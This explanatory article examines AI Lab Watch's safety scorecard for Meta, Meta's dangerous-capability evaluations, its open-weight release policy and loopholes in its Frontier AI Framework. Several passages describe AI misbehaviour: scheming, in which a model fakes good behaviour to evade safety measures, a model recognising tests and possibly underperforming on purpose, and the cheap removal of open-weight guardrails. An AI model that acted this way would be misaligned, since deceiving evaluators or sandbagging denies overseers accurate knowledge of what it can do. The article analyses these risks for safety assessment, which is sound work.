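# AI Lab Watch's assessment of Meta's AI safety practices

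## What is AI Lab Watch, and how did Meta come to score 5%?

AI Lab Watch is a website where Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI strategy and governance, scored AI companies on what they do about extreme risks from their own systems. He was mainly concerned with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a loss on that scale. He launched the site in April 2024 and stopped maintaining it in September 2025. In July 2025 he gave Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram and the developer of the Llama models, 5% overall. Even the top company, Anthropic, scored only 27%, but Meta was far behind the three leaders.

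Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the site as unincorporated, unfunded and his alone, with no ties to any organisation. He listed actions that he thought a leading AI company should take, then searched public information for signs that each company had taken them. He therefore could not count good work that a company had kept private.

Stein-Perlman had first hoped that the site would get attention, but a few weeks before the launch he realised that it probably wouldn't. He launched anyway, largely to get feedback and decide whether to go on. When a commenter suggested a version for a wider public, he answered that it would need several things, which his own site lacked: criteria that more people could accept, with less stress on existential risk; a credible organisation behind it; and recognised experts scoring by a set process.

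### Some terms

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that developers adjust in training and that determine how the model responds. Most leading companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. A company that releases open weights publishes these numbers so that anyone can download, run and retrain the model. Meta did this with its Llama models.

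*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists more open research and testing among the benefits of open weights. But a developer that releases weights gives up control of the model. Safeguards limit harm from a capable model, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its output, or restricting who can use it. Someone who holds the weights can switch off the filters and train the refusals away, and the developer can't recall the copies.

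A dangerous-capability evaluation (or "eval") tests whether a model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies publish the results in model reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that these reports also let outsiders examine how the company ran its tests. Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could already do with resources such as a search engine and textbooks.

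Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability, for instance by giving it tools, letting it reason step by step or allowing it several attempts. A model that fails a test after weak elicitation may still succeed for a determined user, so a low result means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried. Stein-Perlman thought companies in general tried too little, and he made that complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He scored all three well above Meta.

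### The scorecard of July 2025

Stein-Perlman replaced the 2024 scorecard in May 2025. He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he had redone the content from scratch and that Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, had designed the new site. He also announced a sister site about companies' evaluations in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*.

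The new scorecard has seven categories, each made up of narrower criteria. Stein-Perlman weighted the categories and criteria by how important they currently are for safety and how much they reveal about a company. Risk assessment, the heaviest category, covers dangerous-capability evaluations and experiments on uplift. The next is scheming, in which an AI system fakes good behaviour and gets around safety measures to gain power. For this category, he looked for preparations to prevent or catch scheming, especially when a company uses its own models internally.

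"Boosting safety research" covers published research on extreme risks and help for outside researchers, such as mentoring and deep access to models. Misuse prevention concerns models that a company offers through an API, once they are capable enough to enable a catastrophe. The security category concerns whether the company could protect its model weights and code from the world's most capable attackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. The two categories with the least weight are sharing information about risks and incidents, and planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard.

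These are the scores of 13 July 2025 for Meta and four of the other six companies:

| Category | Weight | Meta | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 1% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 2% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 28% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 0% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
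| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 0% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 0% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| **Overall** | 100% | **5%** | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **3%** |

Microsoft got 3% and the Chinese company DeepSeek 1%.

To get the overall score, multiply each category score by its weight and add up the results. Meta's four zeros drop out, which leaves

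0.27 × 1 + 0.21 × 2 + 0.14 × 28 = 0.27 + 0.42 + 3.92 = 4.61,

and the site shows this as 5%. The published category scores are whole numbers, so a sum of this kind can miss the site's own total by a fraction. (For DeepSeek it gives 1.54, and the site shows 1%.) For the other six companies the sum rounds to the published figure.

Safety research therefore accounts for 3.92 of Meta's 4.61 points, or 85%. Some of this may not come from published papers, because the category also covers help for outside researchers, which arguably includes releasing open weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), part of another assessment of AI companies, lists Meta's public weights as such help. But it also lists DeepSeek's, and Stein-Perlman gave DeepSeek only 8% in this category. If he treated the two companies alike, open weights account for at most 8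 of Meta's 28 percentage points, and most of the rest presumably reflects research.

The 2% for scheming is even less informative about Meta in particular, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek also scored 2%, and the best score in the category was DeepMind's 8%. No company scored above 12% for misuse prevention or 5% for security. These three categories carry 45% of the weight, and in all of them Stein-Perlman was asking whether companies were ready for systems more dangerous than the ones they had. This is a large part of why even Anthropic scored 27% overall.

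Stein-Perlman called the weights largely judgement calls, but counting all seven categories equally would hardly change the gap between Meta and the leaders. Meta would score 4.4% (31 ÷ 7), tying with xAI, while Anthropic would score 25.6%, DeepMind 20.1% and OpenAI 15.4%.

No choice of weights could put Meta ahead of Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, because Anthropic and DeepMind score higher in every category and OpenAI scores at least as high in every category. Meta ranks above xAI only because Stein-Perlman gave safety research more weight than information sharing. The two companies' scores differ only in those categories: Meta has 28% for research and xAI has 0%, while xAI has 28% for information sharing and Meta has 0%. The order of the lowest-scoring companies therefore depends partly on the weights. Meta's distance from the top comes from the category scores, so anyone who thinks 5%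 is unfair has to dispute those scores or the criteria behind them.

Stein-Perlman changed some scores before he stopped. In the last known version of the site, Meta scores 6% for risk assessment, up from 1%, and 25% for safety research, down from 28%. He gave no reason on the front page. Other companies' scores changed in similar ways. xAI's risk assessment score also rose from 1% to 6%, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft all lost a few points for research. If the weights and Meta's zeros stayed as they were in July, Meta's new total is 5.54%.

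According to a notice on the front page of that version, he no longer maintains the site as of September 2025 and may return to it or hand it to someone else. The last issue of his newsletter came out the same month, according to the *AI Lab Watch* listing on Reletter, a newsletter directory. His scores don't cover anything Meta did later.

### Hendrycks's objections

The most detailed criticism of the method came from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, within days of the 2024 launch. Hendrycks agreed with Stein-Perlman that AI could be extremely dangerous, which makes his objections more interesting than a company's would be. Stein-Perlman thanked him for the feedback and said he had some factual disagreements, which he might add later, but he answered a few points more fully.

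Hendrycks's broadest objection was that a site about "extreme risks" focused on only one of them, rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control and act against people's interests. He thought the risk assessment criteria emphasized scheming more than biological weapons, and that research on supervising very capable AI systems earned points under three separate headings. He wanted the site to be open about this perspective or to broaden it.

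The 2025 version drops the three headings and gives scheming its own category, so its weight is easy to see. That weight is still large, at 21% compared with 12% for misuse. Someone who worries more about terrorists using a chatbot than about a scheming AI can reasonably reject that balance, but changing it would hardly help Meta. If the scheming category were removed and the other weights scaled up to total 100%, Meta would get 5.3% and Anthropic 34%. If the whole 21% went to misuse prevention, where Meta has zero, Meta would drop to 4.2%.

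Hendrycks also objected to giving companies points for voluntary commitments, which they can easily break, but he was not entirely consistent about this. In the same comment, he found it odd that Microsoft had 1% for risk assessment, since it had promised the White House to do such assessments. Two days after that launch-week exchange on security began, he asked for OpenAI to get more credit for promising 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, a group working on how to control future AI systems.

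Stein-Perlman replied that the pledge was smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and that amount might be quite small by 2027 because computing power was growing exponentially. Hendrycks answered that OpenAI employees outside the team were complaining that it had too much computing power. A later commenter asked whether OpenAI's alignment score should now fall to zero because the team no longer existed, which rather supports Hendrycks's original point about promises.

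The objection still partly applies to the 2025 scorecard. Four of the seven categories concern whether a company is preparing or planning for something, and outsiders can't easily tell a serious plan from a well-written promise. But if Stein-Perlman was too generous to promises, Meta didn't benefit. It had a written policy on catastrophic risks, the Frontier AI Framework, which Stein-Perlman shared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 February 2025. Five months later he gave the company zero for both misuse prevention and planning.

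One objection concerned Meta directly. The 2024 site had a category for companies' alignment research, which is research on making AI systems do what people want. Stein-Perlman had written there that companies other than the leading few published "basically no alignment research". Hendrycks pointed out that Meta had published dozens of papers under that name. He thought some of them were not so different from work like Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback based on written principles. He regarded such work as general improvement of AI rather than safety research, but objected that if it counted for one company, it should count for the other. He suspected that what really mattered was whether the researchers came from effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. He also thought that Meta's people were doing a good job on safety, including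 on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

Stein-Perlman did move in those circles, but he also criticised the companies he scored highest. In May 2024 he published one post calling DeepMind's safety framework "weak and unambitious" and another suggesting that the trust meant to oversee Anthropic might be powerless. These posts don't settle whether he was fair in deciding what counted as alignment research.

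By 2025 the complaint was much weaker. Meta's 28% for safety research is the fourth-highest score of seven and accounts for nearly all of its overall score. The category still covers only research focused on extreme risks, and deciding what qualifies takes judgement, so 28% may be too low. But even a score of 100% for research would raise Meta's overall score only to 14.7%, below OpenAI's 17.4%.

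Hendrycks and Stein-Perlman mostly agreed on security. Hendrycks thought the 2024 scores looked reversed, because big technology companies have protected valuable data for far longer than Anthropic or OpenAI have existed. He said Google reliably used physical security keys for logging in and other places did not. Stein-Perlman had the same impression that Google's security was better, but he knew of no objective criteria that would capture this and could be checked from public information. In 2025, Stein-Perlman instead assessed readiness for the most capable attackers, and DeepMind came first with 5%. Experience with ordinary security does not show that a company is ready for those attackers. The assessment is still limited by what is public, so Meta could have better plans than its zero suggests.

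Some of the other objections no longer apply, such as those to a 2024 category on internal governance, which the new scorecard lacks. Hendrycks's complaint that the site penalised open weights is still relevant, as is his suggestion that companies should gain or lose points for how they behave towards legislation. Stein-Perlman said in 2024 that he would link to a good account of such behaviour if one appeared, and he devoted the last issue of his newsletter to companies' policy advocacy, but he never made it a category.

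Stein-Perlman wrote on the front page of the 2025 site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", and when he announced the new scorecard he called it mostly a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed real information and were "much better than nothing". Another reader, Anders Lindström, asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean, and got no answer.

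A company with a score of 100% would fully meet every criterion on Stein-Perlman's list. Meta's 5% is the weighted share of that list for which he found public evidence, not an estimate of how likely Meta is to cause a disaster. The reasons for the low marks are in the written comments. For risk assessment, where Meta lost the most points, the comments are about how the company tested its models.

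## Why did Stein-Perlman distrust Meta's tests for dangerous capabilities?

Stein-Perlman thought Meta hardly tried to bring out what its models could do, and then treated their low scores as a sign of safety. He also thought Meta published too little for anyone else to check its tests.

He set out the standard behind these complaints in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* in September 2024. A company should publish its results and methods, except where the test questions could themselves help someone build a weapon. In that case it should publish a small sample and share more in private. It should test a version of the model without refusal training, because refusals hide what the model can do. It should give the model tools, let it reason in writing and allow it several attempts wherever a real attacker would have them. Testers should read the transcripts to check whether the model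 failed because of a trivial mistake that a user would fix.

Stein-Perlman also wanted companies to decide in advance what score would count as dangerous, with a safety margin in case their tests had missed some ability. He thought they should give outside testers access before release and let them publish their findings. The testers he named were the British and American governments' AI safety institutes and two research groups, METR and Apollo Research.

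Stein-Perlman ranked the companies "DeepMind > OpenAI ≥ Anthropic >>> Meta >> everyone else". Meta ran some tests, while xAI and Amazon seemed to run none. He endorsed this ranking only weakly. It mostly reflected what companies visibly did, and he hadn't worked out whose tests were any good, which he thought might matter more. Even the three leaders did poorly on thresholds and outside access. He admitted that he had not read Meta's automated cybersecurity tests carefully, and his best evidence against them came from researchers at Google.

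### The CyberSecEval 2 case

In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3 and Code Llama models alongside others, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Most of their tests checked whether a model would misbehave, for instance by agreeing to help with an attack. Stein-Perlman thought such tests mattered little, especially for a company that releases model weights, because users can easily get around refusals.

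One part did measure the models' ability to exploit flaws in programs of about 100 lines. The team generated the programs at random so that no model could have memorised the answers. Some of the flaws were buffer overflows. A buffer is a stretch of memory set aside for data. If a program copies in a longer input without checking its length, the extra characters overwrite whatever is stored next, and an attacker can use this to change what the program does. In one test program, a 92-byte text buffer comes just before a number in memory. A model scored 0.5 for finding an input long enough to change the number, and the full 1.0 for changing it to a value within a range of 22.

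None of the models did well. Most scored zero on both the buffer overflow tests and the database attack tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". They added that this ability might grow as models got better at coding.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), who look for security flaws in software at Google's Project Zero, thought the set-up was unrealistically hard. The model received the whole program and had to reply with only the input that would break it. It could not write out any reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss, all of which a human researcher would do. Glazunov and Brand reran two groups of the tests with Naptime, a system that gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts, and allowed it up to 16 steps per attempt. They also let each model make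 up to 20 separate attempts and counted the best one, since a computer can check whether an attack has worked.

They reported that the top score on buffer overflows rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and on "advanced memory corruption", a more varied group of memory flaws, from 0.24 to 0.76. Both of the new scores are GPT-4 Turbo's. Its results show how much each change contributed:

| GPT-4 Turbo's set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
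|---|---|---|---|
| Score in Meta's paper | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt, best of 20 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, best of 20 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflow tests, extra attempts alone helped little and produced only partial solutions. Reasoning and tools raised the score to 0.71 on a single attempt.

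The gain on memory corruption is less impressive than the headline figure suggests. GPT-4 Turbo started from 0.16, so the 0.24 presumably belongs to another model. A tool that detects crashes more reliably also raised the two best-of-20 scores; by itself, it doubled the single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32. Some programs also had a check that unintentionally crashed on ordinary wrong input, so a model could pass without finding the planted flaw. Removing this shortcut lowered GPT-4 Turbo's best score to 0.55.

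Glazunov and Brand tested two OpenAI models and two of Google's Gemini models, but no Llama model. Stein-Perlman did not make this clear in 2025, when he wrote that Meta had found low scores for "its models" and that other researchers had then raised one score from 5% to 100%. This sounds as if Llama had scored 100%. Llama 3 might have gained much less. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved on buffer overflows, going from 0.19 to 0.21 over 20 attempts, and Glazunov and Brand thought a model had to be fairly capable to benefit much from the tools.

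Still, the rerun undermines Meta's reasoning, because Bhatt and colleagues had drawn their conclusion about language models in general and had tested GPT-4 Turbo themselves. The model scored low largely because of how they had asked the question, and a low score that can rise to 100% with a debugger and space to reason is poor evidence that a model is harmless.

Everyone more or less agreed with Meta that the models were harmless. Stein-Perlman wrote that the model "didn't actually have dangerous cyber capabilities" and that only Meta's reasoning was wrong. Glazunov and Brand thought that such systems needed substantial progress before they would make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. A test like this always contains a flaw and a known place to enter input, whereas much of the work with real software is finding the right place to look.

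Bhatt and colleagues had written that a model that could reliably solve their challenges would have made a "significant breakthrough" in exploiting flaws. GPT-4 Turbo solved every buffer overflow challenge within ten attempts, but the people who got it to do so were not alarmed. At least for that group of tests, neither a low score nor a perfect one showed whether a model was dangerous.

### CyberSecEval 3 and the Llama tests

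Meta released the next version, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), in July 2024. It cited Naptime and acknowledged that tools and better agent software could improve the results, but left this for future work and kept the old method. Under that method, the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 22% higher than GPT-4 Turbo. Stein-Perlman complained that Meta had acknowledged the problem and "still does no elicitation".

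This criticism is fair for the tests that Project Zero had rerun, but too harsh for the whole paper. For a test of scam messages, Wan and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 without refusal training, as Stein-Perlman recommended. In another test, Llama 3 ran commands on one computer to attack a second one with known flaws, and could choose each command based on the result of the last. It never got an exploit to work in 85 runs. But the team had not prompted it to reason step by step, and they warned that skilled users might do better with fine-tuning or better agent software. They still rated the risk of autonomous attacks as low because of the model's "very limited assessed capabilities". CyberSecEval 2 had used the same reasoning, but without that warning.

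They also measured uplift with 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half of them experts in offensive security. Each volunteer spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model and then an hour on a similar one with Llama 3. Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model, while experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the team called any benefit to novices marginal and inconsistent.

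The study was too weak to show much more than that. The team acknowledged that the study could detect only large effects. All the volunteers did the challenge without the model first, so practice may have improved their results with it, but some were short of time in the second hour. The results are compatible with a moderate benefit to novices. Stein-Perlman's verdict on the study was "I don't know".

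He was more critical of Meta's chemical and biological study of Llama 3, which he summed up as "few details; results not reported". The second half is not quite right, because Meta reported "no significant uplift" from the model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In six-hour sessions, teams of two planned a fictitious attack, some using only the internet and others also using Llama 3. Meta recruited people with and without formal training in the relevant fields. To judge the result, a reader needs the number of teams, their scores and the smallest effect the study could have detected.

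Meta elicited the model's capabilities better in this study than Stein-Perlman's general description of the company suggests. The model could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance.

Meta disclosed even less about its tests of Llama 4, in 2025. It said that it had tested the models for biological and cyber capabilities, but it didn't share the results. Stein-Perlman guessed that the tests were "probably really bad", and added that nobody could know because Meta would not say what it had done. Outsiders have no reason to assume that unpublished tests were good, particularly after CyberSecEval 2.

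A commenter on *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* had also warned that Meta's tests might measure a weaker system than the one people ended up using. This would happen if Meta released Llama 4's weights and other people later trained the model to reason at length, as OpenAI had done with its o1 model.

### How much worse was Meta than the others?

By June 2025 Stein-Perlman was nearly as unhappy with the companies he ranked highest. His main complaint about OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic was that they reported strong results and declared their models safe without explaining why the results supported that conclusion. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of its biology tests, but OpenAI still judged that the model couldn't meaningfully help novices with biological threats, and didn't say what result would have changed its mind.

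He also gave examples of weak elicitation by Anthropic and DeepMind. On some AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although METR had already got 0.51 from its predecessor. DeepMind reported about 0.15 on a similar test and later recalculated the score as about 0.72, after giving the model credit for multiple attempts. These gaps are smaller than the jump from 0.05 to 1.00, but they reflect the same kind of error.

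Meta was therefore not alone in testing its models badly. The clearest difference in 2025 was that the other three companies had published enough for Stein-Perlman to argue with them in detail, while Meta had not done so for Llama 4. This probably largely explains why he scored Meta so far below them for risk assessment that July.

"Maybe dangerous capability evals don't really matter," Stein-Perlman wrote. The usual argument for them is that a company learns about a risk and responds to it, but he didn't expect the results to change companies' safeguards or release decisions much. He thought they might help inform governments, though he didn't really see that happening either.

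### The Muse Spark reports

Stein-Perlman never scored Muse Spark, a model that Meta released in 2026 through its Meta AI assistant, but his criteria are easy to apply to what Meta published. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), from July, contain far more than Meta had released about Llama 4. Meta rated the models under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, the revised version of its risk policy. A model is "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophic scenarios in that policy. These are Meta's ratings before any safeguards:

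| Domain | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | High |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate | High not ruled out |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Meta judged that, with safeguards, the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" in all three domains, and it released both models. In July, Meta mostly wrote that it could not rule out a "high" rating for cybersecurity, but in one summary it wrote that the model had demonstrated capabilities at that level. Either way, it applied safeguards as if the rating were high.

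Stein-Perlman's complaint about missing results no longer holds. Meta gave scores on named tests, usually next to those of competing models and sometimes next to those of human experts. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, Muse Spark solved 65.4% on a single attempt and version 1.1 solved 92.9%. On CyberGym, where the model has to trigger known flaws in real open-source software, the score rose from 43.5% to 59.0%, well below the 81.8% that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored. Version 1.1 was much weaker at turning a known flaw into a working attack, and completed 5 of 869 tasks within two hours. It completed one of ten simulated attacks on whole networks, and did so once in 20 attempts.

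Meta's elicitation has changed a lot since CyberSecEval 2. For the hacking tests, Meta gave the April model a command line and Python, up to 24 hours per attempt and as many as 30 attempts on Cybench. For both models, it showed how scores rose with the amount of text they could generate. In April it also ran a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.6, in Meta's agent software and got 72.2% on CyberGym, compared with the 66.6% Anthropic had reported. Stein-Perlman had proposed a similar check in 2024, and the result suggests that Meta's software wasn't limiting its own model's performance.

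Meta's tests still have some gaps. When Meta read the CyberGym transcripts for version 1.1, it found that the model rarely used a debugger, though it succeeded in 73% of attempts with one and 57% without. That may be because the model used the debugger on easier tasks. But Meta attributed the pattern to inconsistent tool use rather than a lack of ability, and a skilled user might correct that with better instructions. In April, Meta also left out malicious fine-tuning, reasoning that users would not have the weights.

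Weak elicitation matters less when a company has already rated its model "high risk". Meta gave Muse Spark that rating in biology, so even if its tests understated what the model could do, the question becomes whether the safeguards work. Stein-Perlman's earlier complaint about elicitation matters most for the ratings that stayed at moderate, which were cybersecurity in April and loss of control in both reports.

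Meta has addressed the complaint about thresholds least well. For the April report, it worked with Faculty, an outside firm, on 44 tasks that cover the steps where someone planning a chemical or biological attack would probably get stuck. A task counted as "possibly enabling" if the model earned at least 50% of the available points, and as "likely enabling" at 70%. Muse Spark scored at least 50% on 30 of the 44 tasks. It had no tools, so Meta called these results a lower bound.

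But Meta didn't say how many such tasks would make a model high risk, and it acknowledged that experts disagreed about what level of success would really help an attacker. It also gave no cut-off when it explained its cybersecurity ratings, so it isn't clear which score, if any, would have changed the rating. The scores rose between April and July, and Meta had begun to offer the model through an API, where developers can build their own agents around it.

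Meta was more specific about loss of control. In April it had set a threshold of half the tasks in a difficult programming test. Version 1.1 solved 24 of 42, so Meta ran further tests before keeping the rating at moderate or lower. Stein-Perlman had suggested this kind of trigger for companies that could not define the dangerous level itself.

Irregular, a security company, tested Muse Spark independently with its own agent software. The model solved 19 of 27 single-skill challenges and none of the ten network attacks. Meta got similar results when it ran the same challenges. Apollo Research, one of the groups on Stein-Perlman's list, tested the model's behaviour and found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen, meaning the model often recognised that it was being tested.

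Apollo's finding raises a problem that more tools and attempts don't solve, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it. In a follow-up, Meta found signs that awareness of being tested had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. For version 1.1, Meta found that the model voiced suspicion of being tested in only about 2% of its answers on dangerous-capability tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but Meta could count only the suspicions the model stated.

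Stein-Perlman doubted that such results would affect Meta's decisions. By Meta's account, the chemical and biological results did, because the "high risk" rating meant that it could not release Muse Spark until it had put safeguards in place and checked them. However, Meta had already turned on these safeguards, after only a preliminary assessment, for early versions that it tried out on a small share of users. It may well have kept them for the full release whatever the final scores had been.

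## When would Meta withhold a model's weights?

Meta protected Muse Spark partly with guardrails in its products and automated monitoring of live traffic, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Neither works on a copy that someone else runs, and the safeguards trained into a model can be cheap to remove. Researchers destroyed Llama 2's guardrails for $200, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024). Users can also train a model to be better at something dangerous and then publish the result for people who couldn't have done the training themselves.

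A safety test of an open model has to cover what the model could do after someone tampers with it. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, complained that Meta had run "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". The complaint was a little too sweeping, because Wan and colleagues had generated scam messages with a version of Llama 3 that had no refusal training. But the Center found no sign of a similar test for biological weapons.

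There is also a serious case for publishing weights. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines described safe open models as public goods, because they let many people develop AI, work on its safety and inspect how a developer trained it. The company, which publishes weights itself, acknowledges the misuse risks. It proposes assessing whether the world is ready for a model, as well as the model itself, and releasing models in stages.

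### Did the 2024 scorecard penalise openness?

Companies could meet one criterion in Stein-Perlman's 2024 scorecard by keeping their most powerful models private, offering them through an API, or naming a risk assessment result that would make them stop publishing weights. But the same category also gave points for measures that nobody can enforce on open weights, such as checking customers' identities. Hendrycks thought this amounted to a penalty for open-sourcing, which he called "not clearly bad right now". He added that Meta withheld some models, including many image and video models, because of deepfakes.

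Another commenter, who had given Stein-Perlman feedback on the project, at first disagreed with Hendrycks but then decided that he had found "a bug". This commenter thought a company with an excellent risk assessment policy should pass even if it publishes weights, as long as the benefits justify it. Releasing Llama 3 70B would probably be good, the commenter thought, if it was part of a good overall policy, set no bad precedent and revealed no secrets about the model's design. The commenter also thought many of the countermeasures on the list weren't worthwhile yet, because models of that time posed little risk.

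Stein-Perlman agreed this was a flaw. He admitted that his site had lines like "these criteria require keeping weights private", which contradicted his own principle, but he didn't think fixing it would change any company's score. This seems right for Meta, because a company needed a sound policy to benefit from the fix, and Meta didn't publish one until about nine months later.

The 2025 scorecard still barely accounted for open weights, because its misuse category covered only models offered through an API. Meta scored zero in that category. Full marks would have raised its overall score from 4.6% to 16.6%, just under OpenAI's, so the category's design could matter a lot to Meta. But a fairer criterion is unlikely to have given Meta full marks.

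### The Frontier AI Framework

Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, in connection with an international AI summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to identify the risks they would consider intolerable. Meta published its answer, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025, a week before the deadline at the next summit in Paris. Stein-Perlman expected companies to publish several more such policies that week to look as if they were keeping their promise.

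In the framework, Meta (2025) listed six catastrophic outcomes:

- an automated attack that takes over a well-protected corporate network from start to finish;
- automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them;
- widespread economic damage from long-running scams on a large scale;
- the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skills;
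- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known ones, to highly skilled people;
- the development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled people.

For each outcome, Meta wrote at least one "threat scenario" describing an essential part of the route to the catastrophe. If a model doesn't give significant uplift towards any scenario, Meta rates it "moderate" and may release it. If the uplift is significant, Meta rates the model "high", does not release it, limits access to a core research team and tries to reduce the risk to moderate.

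Meta considers a model "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta can't mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment context. Meta then stops development and limits access to a small number of experts. It set no score thresholds between risk levels because it thought the science of evaluation wasn't good enough yet. Senior staff make the final decision after experts review the evidence.

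In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy said Meta had made a "refreshing concession" by accepting that some models might be too dangerous to release, after campaigning so hard for open models. The Center also credited Meta with keeping its promise and considering attacks by both states and other groups. But it found it strange that the framework covered only misuse when experts were predicting a year of AI agents, and it stressed that no American law required Meta to follow its own rules.

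### Ways round the limits

Stein-Perlman interpreted Meta as mostly saying that it would keep a dangerous model's weights private and make any API version reasonably hard to misuse. But he saw several loopholes, and by September 2025 he was calling the framework "~meaningless". The loopholes are real, but not all of them affect the release of weights.

Meta defines a model as "uniquely" enabling a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. The Center for AI Policy had asked whether a model would still count if another one could do the same thing. Read literally, the definition excludes such a model. But Meta uses this test only for the critical rating, which concerns whether to stop development, and significant uplift is enough to block a release.

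Stein-Perlman also thought that Meta could easily avoid stopping development by narrowing the "proposed deployment context", or by pointing to safeguards so aggressive that they would make the model much less useful. The text allows this. For instance, Meta could plan to use a critical model only in-house and argue that this mitigated the risk. This weakens the promise to stop, but it would not help Meta publish the weights, because an open release is the widest possible deployment.

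Meta can also lower a critical rating. It first checks whether another barrier remains between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds a new scenario to the framework and tests the model again, and the rating can drop to "high".

The most important loophole for weights is the baseline for uplift. Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison with people who have only existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". If an existing model already helps a terrorist just as much, a new one provides no uplift, so Meta can rate it as moderate and publish the weights. The definition isn't limited to open models, so even a model that another company keeps behind strict filters could count as an existing resource.

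The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model has to have all the "enabling capabilities" for a threat before it exceeds a threshold. The framework doesn't quite require this, because its definition of "high" could cover a model that greatly helps with only some of the tasks. But Meta first tests whether a model has all these capabilities, and does further tests if it does. A model that lacks some of them may never get the study that would show how much it helps with the rest.

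Stein-Perlman thought the bar for the cyber outcomes was very high, and the details support his view. In one scenario, the AI has to find and exploit flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, and do so for significantly less than criminals would charge.

### The Code World Model release

The clearest example of Meta using the framework is its release, in September 2025, of the weights of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes and reasons about code. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which Meta first published with the model, compares it with three models that anyone could already download: Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

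These are some of the results, in per cent. For the two hacking tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded in any of ten attempts.

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | – |
| Exploiting flaws in compiled programs | 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | – |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 22.0 |
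| Work with human pathogens | 31.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 | 31.0 |
| Finding errors in lab protocols | 17.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 | – |

In every row, at least one of the other models matched or beat Code World Model. Meta's team concluded that it posed no frontier risks beyond those already present, rated it "moderate" and released it. The comparison also gave outsiders some scores for Llama 4, whose test results Meta had not shared when it released that model.

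Code World Model did about as well as human experts on the two tests that concern viruses and other pathogens, so the results don't show that it is harmless in absolute terms. Meta argued that attackers could already get something at least as good.

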